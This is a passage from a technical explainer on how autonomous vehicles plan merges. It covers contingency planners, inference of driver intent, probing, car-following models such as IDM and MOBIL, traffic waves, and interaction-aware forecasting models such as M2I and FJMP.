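### Plans that branch

A contingency plan has a different continuation for each thing the other driver may turn out to do. Suppose A can still drop back if C holds its speed, and that this costs A 1 point in lost time instead of the 20 points for a collision. If C yields with probability $p$, starting the merge now gives A

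$$4p - (1-p) = 5p - 1,$$

which is above zero whenever $p$ is more than 0.2. At 57.5%, A gains about 1.9 points on average without having learned anything about the driver. A reliable escape route can be worth more than a much better forecast.

Rhinehart, He and colleagues (2021), in *Contingencies from Observations*, distinguish planners by whether they branch and by how they treat the AV's influence. They tested three kinds in the driving simulator CARLA, in 90 runs each:

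| Planner | What it would do at the merge | Reached the goal | Reached it as fast as an expert, with no near-collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed plan | Wait until C has passed | 90 | 0 |
| Branches but ignores the AV's influence | Wait, and enter if C happens to slow down | not tested | not tested |
| Branches and includes the AV's influence | Edge over, then enter or drop back | 83 | 82 |
| Assumes control of everyone | Enter, counting on C to yield | 82 | 30 |

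A fixed plan has to work whatever C does, so A waits. A plan that branches but leaves out A's influence on C can take advantage of a courteous driver who slows down unprompted, but it gives A no reason to edge over, because C is forecast to do the same either way. The planner that assumes it controls everyone searches for the best pair of trajectories for A and C, then acts as if C will follow the one chosen for it. Rhinehart and colleagues call this planner "overconfident".

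The tests covered three situations. In one, the AV turned left across the path of an oncoming car that might or might not yield. In another, it moved into the left lane to overtake a car that might speed up to prevent it. In the third, it turned right from a stop sign into a lane where another car was approaching. The branching planner matched the expert in 28 of 30 left turns, 27 of 30 overtaking maneuvers and 27 of 30 right turns. The overconfident planner matched the expert in 9, 12 and 9, and had a near-collision whenever the other car did not yield.

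The branching planner uses a neural network that generates everyone's movements in short steps. At each step, the network works out a typical next position for A, $\mu$, from what all the vehicles have done so far, and a spread, $\sigma$. A's next position is

$$x = \mu + \sigma z.$$

The network draws $z$ at random for an ordinary forecast, but an optimiser chooses its values for a plan. In both, $\mu$ depends on what the others do. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.3 m, the planner has chosen $z = 1$, and $\mu$ is 1 m to the left if C has eased off and 0 m if C has held its speed. A then moves 1.3 m to the left in the first case and 0.3 m in the second. A single list of $z$ values therefore describes a plan that can branch at every step.

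Nobody tested the planner that branches but ignores its influence on other drivers, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from branching and how much from modelling influence. The fixed plan also reached its destination in all 90 runs, compared with 83 for the branching planner, so an operator who cared only about arriving would choose the fixed plan and wait. Scripts controlled the other cars in both the tests and the training data. The AV was also scripted in the training data, and it sometimes pressed on when the other driver had not yielded, so the network could learn what happens then. Recordings of real traffic contain few such cases.

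### When a plan should branch

In many planners, the plan begins with a segment that is the same for every possibility and then splits only once. *CoPlanner*, for example, generates several short opening segments and several long continuations for each. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of the field, describes the trade-off in choosing when to split. A plan that splits early is less cautious, but it is dangerous if A still doesn't know by then what C will do. If the split comes after the end of the planning horizon, A has one fixed plan that must suit every possibility.

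One option is for A to delay the decision as long as it safely can. Suppose A's lane ends 130 m ahead. A needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s if it brakes at 4 m/s², so it can travel for 80 m, or four seconds, before it has to choose between merging and stopping. If each nudge takes two seconds to produce a readable response, A has time for the two it needs. If the lane ended in 100 m, it would have time for only one. According to the review, some recent planners choose the branching time and the trajectory together.

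Another design question is how much weight to give each branch. Phiquepal and Toussaint (2026), in *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space*, weight the costs of a branch, such as discomfort and delay, by its probability. Safety limits apply in full to every branch, however unlikely. For example, let $u$ be how hard A brakes, in m/s², during the shared segment. The ideal is 0 if C is going to yield and 2 if C is going to hold its speed. If the planner minimises the expected squared distance from the ideal,

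$$p\,u^2 + (1-p)(2-u)^2,$$

the best choice is $u = 2(1-p)$. That is 0.85 m/s² when C yields with probability 0.575, and 0.1 m/s² when the probability is 0.95. But suppose A has to brake at 0.5 m/s² or more now in order to be able to fall in behind C later. Then it brakes at 0.5 m/s² even when the chance that C holds its speed is only 5%.

To keep planning fast enough for driving, Phiquepal and Toussaint assume that the AV will know the other person's intention by the next planning cycle. They acknowledge two drawbacks. The planner never acts to gather information, because under this assumption the information will arrive anyway. It also cannot represent a person whose intention depends on what the AV does, such as a pedestrian who becomes more inclined to cross after seeing the car slow down.

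*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a planner that relies less on knowing what other drivers intend. At every step, it computes a trajectory that makes good progress and a fallback trajectory. The fallback must stay within limits based on the set of positions that other vehicles could reach, so a safe manoeuvre remains available even if the forecasts are inaccurate.

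### Inferring whether a driver will proceed or yield

A planner needs models of what "courteous" and "hurried" drivers do. *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) derives them from a game with two roles. A driver who intends to yield is a follower, who doesn't know what the other car will do and picks the action with the best worst case. A driver who intends to proceed is a leader, who assumes the other car will behave like a follower and picks the best action given that assumption.

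Each role implies a slightly different position for C a moment later. The planner compares both predictions with where C actually went and updates its belief by Bayes' rule, starting from even odds. Suppose C ends up 0.25 m from the position predicted for a follower and 0.75 m from the position predicted for a leader, and that prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 m. With normally distributed errors, the follower's prediction makes this position more probable by a factor of

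$$e^{(0.75^2 - 0.25^2)/(2 \times 0.5^2)} = e \approx 2.7,$$

and the belief that C will yield rises from 50% to 73%.

The AV then chooses among 162 trajectories, which differ in when the lane change starts and whether and when the AV abandons it. Among those with a total forecast risk of at most 10%, it takes the one with the highest expected reward. If entering is safe only in front of a follower, the AV must estimate at least a 90% probability that C is one. The planner adds up the risks from different cars, so three cars with a risk of 4% each would rule out a trajectory. The 10% limit would be far too loose if the AV had to complete the trajectory, but it recalculates at every step and can still abandon the lane change.

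Liu and colleagues tested the planner on 198 merges recorded on US Highway 101 in California during the morning rush. The planner took the place of the merging driver and completed 193 merges, ran out of lane in four and collided in one. In one of the successful merges, both the planner and the original human driver first sped up to get ahead of a truck, then merged behind it when it became clear that the truck would not yield.

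These results show that the planner can interpret the motion of other vehicles, but they give little evidence about whether it can influence that motion. Like the recorded pedestrians in Trautman and Krause's test, the recorded cars could not react to the AV and may already have made room for the human driver it replaced.

The inferred role also isn't quite an intention. In another test, a car-following formula controlled three simulated cars that ignored the AV and kept 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle in front. The planner inferred that one of them was probably a follower and merged safely ahead of it. The wrong explanation did no harm because the gap was real, but it could if the AV then expected that car to slow down further.

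A's penalty for staying in its lane grows as the lane runs out. The model makes the bolder assumption that even leaders will foresee A's merge and slow down to enlarge the gap. Some drivers do this, but the bus driver in Mountain View did not.

### Simulating a few policies

Engineers call a decision problem with hidden information of this kind a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A full solution specifies the best action for every belief the AV might hold. Finding it means considering every possible sequence of actions and responses, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps.

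*EPSILON* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents a planning system, tested on public roads, that cuts this tree down in two places. The system builds each five-second plan from whole manoeuvres lasting a second each, such as keeping to the lane or changing left, in an aggressive, moderate or conservative style. A plan starts with whatever the AV is already doing and may change only once. In the right lane of the motorway, A has two manoeuvres in three styles, or six actions. Choosing freely in each of the four remaining seconds would give $6^4 = 1{,}296$ plans, but allowing at most one change leaves 21.

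The system also limits how many combinations of the surrounding drivers' intentions it simulates. It first runs a rough simulation of each plan to find the vehicles that could become dangerous. It then considers every likely intention for those vehicles and only the most probable one for the rest. If vehicles B, C, D and E each had two likely intentions, there would be 16 combinations, but if only C posed a risk to the plan, the system would simulate two.

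In these simulations, the other cars react to the AV at every step, but the lane each driver intends to take stays fixed, and so does the AV's belief about that intention. A standard driver model determines whether a driver makes room, and it may be too optimistic. Ding and colleagues therefore added a safety rule that lets the AV start a lane change only if at least one backup plan, such as cancelling the lane change, also passes the simulation. If no plan passes, the system warns the AV's driver and triggers emergency braking.

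They tested the rule in a situation much like A's, where a broken-down car blocks the lane and the AV has to move into a stream of simulated traffic. In the hardest version, the other cars followed one second apart and yielded only once the AV's centre was within 1.75 m of the middle of their lane. The safety cost in this table measures how far the AV's planned movements broke a set of rules about safe distances, so lower is better:

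| Planner | Changed lanes in time | Average speed | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict-then-plan | No | 7.3 m/s | 42.3 |
| *EPSILON* without the backup rule | Yes | 10.7 m/s | 147.2 |
| *EPSILON* | Yes | 10.8 m/s | 16.8 |

The backup rule did not slow the AV. Because it had a way back, the AV could assume that the car behind would not cooperate and still move to the edge of the lane, wait there, and enter once that car responded. In relaxed traffic, where the other cars kept two seconds apart and yielded sooner, all three planners changed lanes at the same average speed.

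On a desktop computer, the two layers of the system each took less than 50 milliseconds, fast enough for 20 new plans a second. Ding and colleagues also had the system drive a 12.5 km stretch of busy urban expressway four times. More than 80% of its lane changes succeeded. They counted cancelled lane changes as failures, although in some of those the backup plan was working as intended.

### What more branches cost

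Planners that keep more of the tree still need more computing time. The most recent results, published in September, come from *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026), which addresses plans that split only once even though the AV learns about different people at different times. At the merge, C's intention may be clear after two seconds and E's only after four. A plan that splits at two seconds commits A before E's intention is clear, and a plan that splits at four makes no use in the meantime of what A has learned about C. The paper's planner instead splits once for each person.

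The two designs were compared in 100 simulated encounters in which a robot had to get past two people crossing a road one behind the other. The robot succeeded in 66 encounters with a single split and in 94 with two. Two splits also reduced the average time to compute each plan from 1.72 seconds to 0.46. Both designs succeeded in 62 encounters, so the single split worked in four where the double split failed. In some failures, the robot slowed down too much and got stuck. In others, the solver had to stop before settling on a consistent plan, and the robot came too close to somebody.

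A success rate of 94% is a large improvement but still far too low for a road vehicle, and the method is currently too slow. The robot needed 0.46 seconds to plan each step, more than twice the 0.2 seconds that a step represented in the simulation. At 20 m/s, A would travel 9 m in that time. Lechardoy and colleagues also simulated an overtaking manoeuvre among four other vehicles with two possible intentions each. The AV completed it safely, but each plan typically took 2.14 seconds, in which A would travel 43 m at that speed. Each additional driver with two possible intentions doubles the number of scenarios.

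### Acting in order to learn

The nudges in the courteous-and-hurried example served no purpose except to make C's driver respond. Engineers call this probing. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, had an AV work out such moves for itself. Their planner uses the best-reply model of the driver from their other 2016 paper, with one set of weights for attentive drivers and another for distracted ones, who care less about avoiding collisions. The AV earns a reward for reducing its uncertainty, which the planner measures as entropy:

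$$H(b) = -\sum_\theta b(\theta) \log b(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the type of driver. With base-2 logarithms, even odds between two types have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. In the merge example, a nudge moves the belief to 80% one way or the other, which leaves 0.72 bits of entropy, so the vehicle gains 0.28 bits of information. Staying in the lane provides no information if both types of driver respond in the same way. If the vehicle enters the lane outright, 95% of courteous drivers and 20% of hurried drivers would yield, so this move provides 0.48 bits. A planner that maximized only information would therefore choose to enter outright, which is dangerous. Sadigh and colleagues add the ordinary driving reward, including collision avoidance, and set the balance between the two by experiment.

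Even a safe probe is useful only if its result could change what A does. If A cannot back out and a collision carries a 200-point penalty, A should not push in front of either type of driver, so a nudge would bother C without affecting A's decision.

The planner generated three probes: nudging into the next lane, braking in front of the car behind and inching into a junction. Eight people aged 21 to 26 encountered these probes in a driving simulator, sometimes while paying attention and sometimes while playing a game on a phone. The AV identified whether they were attentive more accurately when it probed than when it only watched. Averaged over probing and watching, and over the whole of each encounter, the probability it assigned to a driver being attentive was 66% for attentive drivers and 34% for distracted ones. The AV also adjusted its driving to this estimate, for example by returning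 to its own lane when the driver seemed distracted.

Sadigh and colleagues note that an attentive driver may respond to a nudge from the AV by slowing down or, if aggressive, by speeding up. Both responses show that the driver has seen the AV, but only slowing down helps it merge.

*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) shows that an AV can misjudge a driver's preferences if it only watches. In one simulation, a driver who wanted to travel at 25 m/s was stuck behind an AV. When the AV only watched, it estimated the driver's preferred speed at 19.9 m/s, because the driver could go no faster than the AV in front. With probing, the estimate was 23.6 m/s. In another simulation, the AV estimated the driver's preferred following gap at 48 m by probing and 109 m by watching, while real drivers at that speed leave about 42 m on average.

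But these estimates took 50 and 70 seconds, and A has only four seconds. The approach suits a car that the AV has been driving near for a while better than one it has just encountered at the end of a lane. The human driver was also simulated with a formula, which doesn't account for a real driver getting annoyed.

The person being probed pays for the information. Braking is the worst of the probes in this respect, because it is most dangerous for the distracted drivers it is supposed to identify. If an AV slows by 3 m/s with a car 15 m behind, a driver who looks at a phone for three more seconds will use up 9 m of that gap. Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether people accept being probed, and they warn that it might turn a defensive driver into an aggressive one. In that case, the probe changes the very thing it was meant to measure. An indicator is a gentler way to get a response, and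 Rhinehart and colleagues mention it alongside edging forward. (Whether it is fair to probe people at all is a separate question.)

Once Wang and colleagues' AV had determined that the driver behind wanted to go faster, it braked to block that driver until they moved to the inner lane. The driver ended up travelling 20% faster, but the cars already in that lane had to adjust their speed to let them in. A's nudges would have a similar effect on D, which may have to brake when C slows, even if A then does not merge.

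## How do reactions spread along and across lanes?

When C slows for A, D has to respond to C, and E may have to respond to D. In an interaction chain like this, each vehicle reacts to the one before it, so an action can affect vehicles that are not next to its source. Traffic researchers describe each link with a car-following model, a formula that gives a driver's acceleration from the gap to the vehicle in front and the speeds of both. They follow a disturbance down a lane by applying the formula to one driver after another.

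### How hard C brakes

A standard formula of this kind is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which dates from 2000. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, give the driver's acceleration as

$$\dot v = a\,\bigl[\,1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (s^*/s)^2\,\bigr], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

Here $s$ stands for a gap, not for the state of the traffic as in the five-vehicle equation. The last column of this table gives plausible values for C's driver at the moment of the merge:

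| Symbol | Meaning | Value for C |
|---|---|---|
| $v$ | Current speed | 20 m/s |
| $v_0$ | Speed the driver would choose on an empty road | 30 m/s |
| $s$ | Gap to the vehicle in front, bumper to bumper | 35 m, then 15 m |
| $s^*$ | Gap the driver wants in the current situation | 32 m |
| $\Delta v$ | Speed at which the driver is closing on the vehicle in front | 0 |
| $s_0$ | Gap the driver leaves in a stationary queue | 2 m |
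| $T$ | Time gap the driver likes to keep | 1.5 s |
| $a$ | Maximum acceleration | 1 m/s² |
| $b$ | Comfortable braking | 2 m/s² |
| $\delta$ | How late the driver eases off the accelerator when nearing $v_0$ | 4 |

The first two terms in the bracket describe a driver on an open road, who accelerates until they reach $v_0$. The third term makes the driver brake, and it is four times as large at half the desired gap as at the full desired gap.

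Before the merge, C is 35 m behind B, and its acceleration is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{20}{30}\right)^4 - \left(\tfrac{32}{35}\right)^2 = 1 - 0.20 - 0.84 \approx -0.03 \text{ m/s}^2,$$

which means that C more or less holds its speed. If A then enters 15 m ahead of C at the same speed, the third term jumps from 0.84 to 4.55 and C brakes at about 3.7 m/s². The braking eases quickly, because C is soon slower than A and the gap starts to open. Stepping the formula forward in tenths of a second gives about 1.2 m/s² after half a second. C's speed bottoms out at about 18 m/s after two seconds.

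A human driver would probably brake less sharply at first. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2009) examined this fault in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies*, when they adapted the IDM for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. The IDM always leaves enough room in case the vehicle in front makes an emergency stop. They point out that people instead rely on the driver ahead not to stop suddenly for no reason, and often follow well under a second behind without crashing.

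Their revised formula also calculates how much braking would avoid a crash if the vehicle in front kept its current acceleration. If that is much less than the IDM's answer, the driver brakes at little more than the comfortable rate. With A and C at the same steady speed, C needs no braking to avoid a crash, and the revised formula gives

$$0.01 \times 3.75 + 0.99 \times 2 \tanh\!\left(\frac{3.75}{2}\right) \approx 1.9 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

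The function tanh never exceeds 1, which keeps the result close to $b$. In one of their simulations, a car cut in 10 m ahead of another when both were doing 80 km/h. Under the original formula, the second car braked at up to 8 m/s² and slowed to 68 km/h. Under the revised one, it braked at no more than 2 m/s² but still slowed to 69 km/h. The two models differ much less in how much speed C loses than in how hard it brakes, and D mainly has to deal with the lost speed.

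Both formulas apply only when A is in C's lane. They describe what happens after A and C have settled who goes first, and neither models a driver who makes room when another car signals or one who accelerates to close the gap.

### From C to D

D is 15 m behind C. If D's driver had the same settings as C's, D would already be braking hard before A moved, so D's driver must prefer a shorter gap. A time gap of about 0.57 seconds makes 15 m comfortable at this speed. That is shorter than the one second that *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (2008) uses for aggressive drivers.

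If D has this time gap and otherwise the same settings as C, then in the IDM, D starts slowing as soon as C does. D's braking peaks at only about 1 m/s², but after three to four seconds its speed is also down to about 18 m/s. D therefore brakes much more gently than C but loses almost as much speed. D's driver may notice nothing unusual, but the driver behind D still has a slower car in front.

This calculation understates how hard D brakes, because the IDM has no reaction time. If D's driver takes one second to respond, C is by then 1.7 m/s slower and the gap is down to about 14 m, so D starts by braking at about 2.5 m/s², more than twice the earlier peak. A driver who reacts late has to brake harder, and the next driver has to respond to that harder braking.

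### When a dip in speed grows

String instability is the growth of a speed disturbance as it passes from each vehicle to the one behind. If a dip grows by 10% per vehicle, it is $1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$ times as large after ten vehicles. C's loss of 2 m/s would become 5.2 m/s, and the 25th car behind C would have to stop. If the dip instead shrinks by 10% per vehicle, C's loss would fall to about 0.7 m/s after ten vehicles, too little for drivers to notice.

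Whether small disturbances grow depends on what each driver reacts to. Let $k_s$ be how much a driver's acceleration rises for each extra metre of gap, $k_l$ how much it rises for each extra m/s of the car in front, and $k_v$ how much it falls for each extra m/s of the driver's own speed. A small ripple in speed shrinks at this driver, whatever its frequency, if

$$k_v^2 > k_l^2 + 2k_s.$$

Drivers smooth the ripple out if they respond mainly to their own speed and copy it if they respond mainly to the car in front. At the gap where C would hold 20 m/s, the IDM gives 0.220 on the left and 0.216 on the right, so ripples shrink slightly. For D, the figures are 0.907 and 0.927, so slow ripples grow, but by at most about 0.3% per car. Even with instant reactions, both drivers are close to the borderline between shrinking and growing ripples, and a delay pushes them towards growth.

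The same arithmetic applies to braking that reaches A from the front. In the earlier example, a lorry braked 240 m ahead of B with five cars in between, and B later slowed by 6 m/s, from 20 m/s to 14 m/s. The lorry had slowed by only 3.4 m/s if the drop in speed grew by 10% at each of the six steps from the lorry to B, but by 11.3 m/s if it shrank by 10% at each step. So even if A could see the lorry, it couldn't predict B's braking without knowing how the drivers in between follow one another.

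### Waves on a ring road

A ring is convenient for testing string instability because the last driver's reaction reaches the first. In 2008, a Japanese team led by Yuki Sugiyama put 22 vehicles on a 230 m single-lane circuit and asked the drivers to keep to a steady 30 km/h. Traffic flowed smoothly at first. Then a wave formed and travelled backwards round the ring. According to *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model*, in the maths magazine Plus, it forced some cars almost to a stop while others sped up to 40 km/h to catch the car in front. Nothing on the track had caused the wave, as there was no junction, merge or second lane. Each car had only about 10.5 m of road, including its own length.

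Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the experiment on a 260 m ring with 21 or 22 cars. One car could control its own speed, but a person steered it throughout. The researchers told the other drivers to follow as they would in rush hour, without overtaking, and to close any gap that opened. Waves appeared in all three runs, after between 55 and 161 seconds. The researchers let each wave continue for at least 45 seconds before one car changed how it drove.

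The method is simple. A driver caught in a wave speeds up, catches the next car and brakes, over and over. A car that travels at the average speed of the traffic covers the same distance in the same time with far less accelerating and braking, and it passes a smoother motion on to the car behind. In the first run, software held a target speed that someone outside the car had set, going slower only when the gap in front became too small. In the second, a trained human driver did the same with an ordinary speedometer. In the third, software took its target from the car's own recent average speed, so it needed no outside help. The table compares the period when the wave had formed with the best period under control:

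| Who set the speed | Spread of speeds (standard deviation) | Hard braking, per car per km | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, target from outside | 3.31 → 0.64 m/s | 8.58 → 0.12 | 1,827 → 2,085 |
| Trained driver, target from outside | 2.36 → 1.19 m/s | 9.50 → 2.27 | 1,828 → 2,008 |
| Software, target from its own average | 3.85 → 1.74 m/s | 9.66 → 2.47 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

Fuel consumption fell by 42.5%, 22.1% and 28.1%. In the first run, the wave weakened when the software took over, grew again when the researchers raised the target speed from 7.5 to 8 m/s, weakened when they lowered it and returned once the software was off. This is good evidence that the one car caused the changes in the wave. The useful range of target speeds was also narrow, since an increase of 0.5 m/s was enough to bring the wave back.

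Stern and colleagues write that a single AV can "control the flow" of at least 20 human-driven cars. In the terms used for A and C, this is influence, because the AV controlled only its own speed. It worked because the other drivers were told to follow closely and had nowhere else to go. On a motorway, drivers could overtake the smoother car or fill the gap in front of it. The researchers mention this problem when they explain why the software should avoid leaving large gaps. Each method also had only one run, and the table shows the best stretch of that run.

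In November 2022 several of the same researchers, working as the CIRCLES consortium, tested the idea in ordinary traffic. They sent 100 cars with modified cruise control into the morning rush on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, where roadside cameras recorded the vehicles around them. In 2025 members of the team described a trend of 15 to 20% lower energy use near the controlled cars. This figure is harder to interpret than the ring results because motorway traffic changes from hour to hour even without smoothing, whereas on the ring the same drivers were observed with the control on and off within minutes.

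These waves typically move upstream at about 15 km/h, according to Treiber and colleagues, which is slow compared with the cars that drive into them. A car 1 km upstream doing 20 m/s would meet the wave after about 41 seconds. If A's merge starts a wave, most of the drivers who brake for it will therefore do so long after A's planning horizon has ended.

### From one lane to the next

Car-following models keep everybody in lane, so they need a second rule for when a driver moves over. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing published a common one in 2007 under the name MOBIL, short for "minimising overall braking induced by lane changes". It uses a car-following model to compare accelerations with and without the lane change. The safety condition concerns the driver who would end up behind:

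$$\tilde a_{\text{new}} \ge -b_{\text{safe}}.$$

The tilde marks an acceleration after the change, "new" is the follower in the target lane, and $b_{\text{safe}}$ is the hardest braking the rule allows the lane changer to impose, about 4 m/s² in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*. A driver who is free to stay put also needs a sufficient incentive:

$$(\tilde a_{\text{self}} - a_{\text{self}}) + p\,\big[(\tilde a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{new}}) + (\tilde a_{\text{old}} - a_{\text{old}})\big] > \Delta a_{\text{th}}.$$

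Here "old" is the follower in the lane the driver is leaving, and $\Delta a_{\text{th}}$ is a small threshold, typically 0.2 m/s², that prevents lane changes for trivial gains. The politeness factor $p$ sets how much the driver weighs other drivers' gains and losses. At 0 the driver ignores them, and at 1 they count as much as the driver's own. As *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020) explains, negative values describe aggressive drivers, who count another driver's loss as a gain. Typical values are between 0 and 0.5.

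A has to merge because its lane is ending, so only the safety condition applies. Under the IDM, C would brake at 3.7 m/s², below the limit of 4, so A may enter. A would fail the test if it left C a gap of less than 14.6 m. But the condition is only as reliable as the car-following model it uses. With the revised formula for cruise control, C's braking barely rises as the gap shrinks, and at equal steady speeds A would pass the test with 2.3 m between the bumpers.

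Neither condition includes D or E. If A had a choice and used the incentive rule, it would count C's 3.7 m/s² loss of acceleration and that of any follower in A's old lane, but nothing for the drivers behind C. Adding D to the sum would not help, because C has not yet slowed at the instant of the merge, so D's gap and closing speed are unchanged and its change in acceleration is zero. The effect on D appears only later, so a planner that accounts for D has to simulate the traffic at least a few seconds ahead.

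*Non-local Evasive Overtaking of Downstream Incidents in Distributed Behavior Planning* (2022) extends MOBIL with an incentive based on speeds further ahead than the nearest vehicles, so that connected vehicles can change lanes early to avoid an incident. This might help A deal with the lorry in front of B, but it doesn't help the drivers behind.

### One lane change leading to another

MOBIL also gives a prediction of what C will do once A is in front of it. Suppose that the left lane is clear ahead of E, and that E's driver has the same settings as C's, so that E is gaining speed at 0.8 m/s². If C stays behind A, it brakes at 3.7 m/s². If C moves left at 20 m/s, it can accelerate at 0.8 m/s² too, a gain of about 4.5. E would then be 30 m behind C and would brake at 0.3 m/s², a loss of 1.1. D would gain about 0.7, because with C gone its gap grows from 15 m to 35 m. With a politeness factor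 of 0.5, the total is

$$4.5 + 0.5 \times (-1.1 + 0.7) = 4.3 \text{ m/s}^2,$$

far above the threshold, and E's braking is well within the safety limit. So the rule predicts that A's merge will cause a second lane change. If D tried to pull out instead, it would enter only 10 m in front of E, who would have to brake at over 9 m/s², and the safety condition forbids that.

The timing of C's lane change affects how hard E has to brake. If C first slows to 18 m/s behind A and then moves left, E has to brake at 1.6 m/s² rather than 0.3 m/s². A hesitant driver in C's position therefore passes on a larger disturbance than a quick one, at least in this model.

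According to *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL*, an aggressive driver can also induce a slower one ahead to change lanes. In the formula, D is the "old" follower, the driver behind C before the lane change. If C is holding D up, D's gain counts in favour of C's lane change, in proportion to C's politeness.

These are properties of a model, and the evidence from real roads is less direct. Stern and colleagues list lane changes among the common triggers of traffic waves, and *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* notes earlier research linking lane changes to traffic breakdowns. Treiber and colleagues report that most breakdowns begin just upstream of a bottleneck, such as a slip road, a closed lane or a hill. Drivers have to merge at slip roads and closed lanes, but those places also have less room per car, so the location alone doesn't show that lane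 changes caused the breakdowns.

Some evidence also suggests that lane changes shouldn't be given too much weight. Sugiyama's drivers produced a wave without changing lanes. Treiber and colleagues reproduced the broad pattern of congestion on several German motorways with a model that has no lane changes and varies only the time gap that drivers keep. A reasonable reading is that dense traffic amplifies whatever disturbs it, and that a merge is one of the larger disturbances it regularly receives. How often a single merge like A's grows into a wave depends on traffic density and on how the next twenty or so drivers follow, and none of these results gives a probability.

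### How forecasting models represent a chain

The IDM and MOBIL are hand-written formulas, while the forecasting models in AVs learn from recordings. The designers of these models have to decide how one vehicle's future may affect another's. *A Joint Prediction Method of Multi-Agent to Reduce Collision Rate* (2024) divides joint forecasting models into those that label who influences whom and those that predict everyone's movements together.

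M2I, from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Tsinghua University, is the best-known system of the first kind. It takes two vehicles, labels one the influencer and the other the reactor, and splits the joint forecast accordingly:

$$p(y_I, y_R \mid x) \approx p(y_I \mid x)\; p(y_R \mid x,\, y_I).$$

M2I uses one network to forecast the influencer as if the reactor did not exist, and a second to forecast the reactor for each of the influencer's possible trajectories. It then keeps the six most probable pairs of trajectories for the next eight seconds. This avoids searching every combination of the two futures. *Anticipating others' behavior on the road* (Zewe, 2022), MIT's own account of the work, reports that M2I was more accurate than competing models on Waymo's recordings.

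The split helps only as far as the forecast of the influencer is right. When M2I was given the influencer's true path, its average error for the reacting vehicle's position after eight seconds was 2.43 m, compared with 3.45 m for an ordinary separate forecast that ignored the influencer. When M2I used its own best forecast of the influencer, the error was 3.49 m, slightly worse than the separate forecast. M2I recovers the advantage by considering several trajectories for the influencer. In a longer chain of reactions, each link would add this kind of error.

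The labels raise a more basic problem for A, because they depend on who goes first, which A and C still have to settle and A's own move helps to settle. In training, the influencer is whichever vehicle reached the shared stretch of road first. C's forecast depends on A's plan only if the model labels A the influencer. If it labels C the influencer, C's forecast is the same whatever A does, and the planner is back to predicting first and planning afterwards.

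M2I also cannot represent two drivers who influence each other. Zewe gives the example of two cars at a four-way stop that each nudge forward because neither driver is sure who should yield. An AV most needs the forecast in unclear cases like this one and the level starts in the Delft merging experiment, although clear cases are far more common and M2I's label was right about 90% of the time.

Rowe, Ethier and colleagues (2022), in *FJMP*, extend the idea from two vehicles to a whole scene. Their network looks at every pair of vehicles and predicts whether one will influence the other, and which. The results form a graph with an arrow from each influencer to each reactor. If the arrows form a loop, the software deletes the least probable arrow in it, and repeats this until no loops remain. It can then forecast the vehicles in order, starting with those that have no arrow pointing at them.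 If A enters ahead of C, and D pulls out in front of E, the forecast becomes

$$p(y_B \mid x)\; p(y_A \mid x, y_B)\; p(y_C \mid x, y_A)\; p(y_D \mid x, y_C)\; p(y_E \mid x, y_D).$$

This is the interaction chain written as a product. To test a plan $\tau$, a planner could delete A's factor and set $y_A = \tau$ in C's factor. The forecast for B would stay the same, while those for C, D and E would change in turn. In Pearl's terms this is an intervention, if the arrows are right and nothing hidden affected both A's move and C's response. But FJMP passes A's whole future trajectory to C's forecast at once, so the forecast could show C reacting to moves that A has not made yet. Tang and colleagues found the same fault in Trajectron++.

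Deleting loops also removes some real influences. E can affect A's chances by boxing D in, which makes C less free to slow down. But the graph can carry influence from A back to E or from E forward to A, not both. If it runs from A back to E, the prediction for A can't account for what E does next. It still reflects E's current position, because the network processes everyone's recent motion before it draws any arrows.

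Forecasting vehicles in order was slightly more accurate than forecasting them all at once. On Argoverse 2, a public set of recorded drives, it reduced the error in vehicles' final positions from 1.995 m to 1.963 m. For vehicles that interacted and did not keep a constant velocity, the error fell from 3.95 m to 3.84 m. On another dataset, working through the graph took 38 milliseconds per scene instead of 10, even with only the strongest links included. Rowe and colleagues warn that long queues in congested traffic could slow the software down, because it cannot start forecasting a car until it has finished the one in front.

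Vehicles can reduce this work by sharing their plans. In *Human-robot interaction for truck platooning using hierarchical dynamic games*, Stefansson, Fisac and colleagues simulated four automated lorries in a line, each sending its planned trajectory to the one behind. When a human driver cut in, only the lorry directly behind the car had to predict the driver's response, using the two-level game from Fisac's earlier work. The lorries further back followed the plans they received. In trials with a person in a driving simulator, the lorry opened a gap when the driver needed to escape an oncoming car and otherwise discouraged the cut-in. D and E send A no plans, so A has to forecast every reaction in the chain.

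Most newer models drop the labels and, like SMART, move all the vehicles forward together in short steps. *Multiple Futures Prediction* (2019), an early model of this type, illustrates the benefit with a driver in an aggressive mood whose path depends on whether another car cuts in. Two cars edging forward at a junction pose no special difficulty, because each can respond to the other's last move. A disturbance can also spread from A to C to D over successive steps without anyone specifying the chain in advance.

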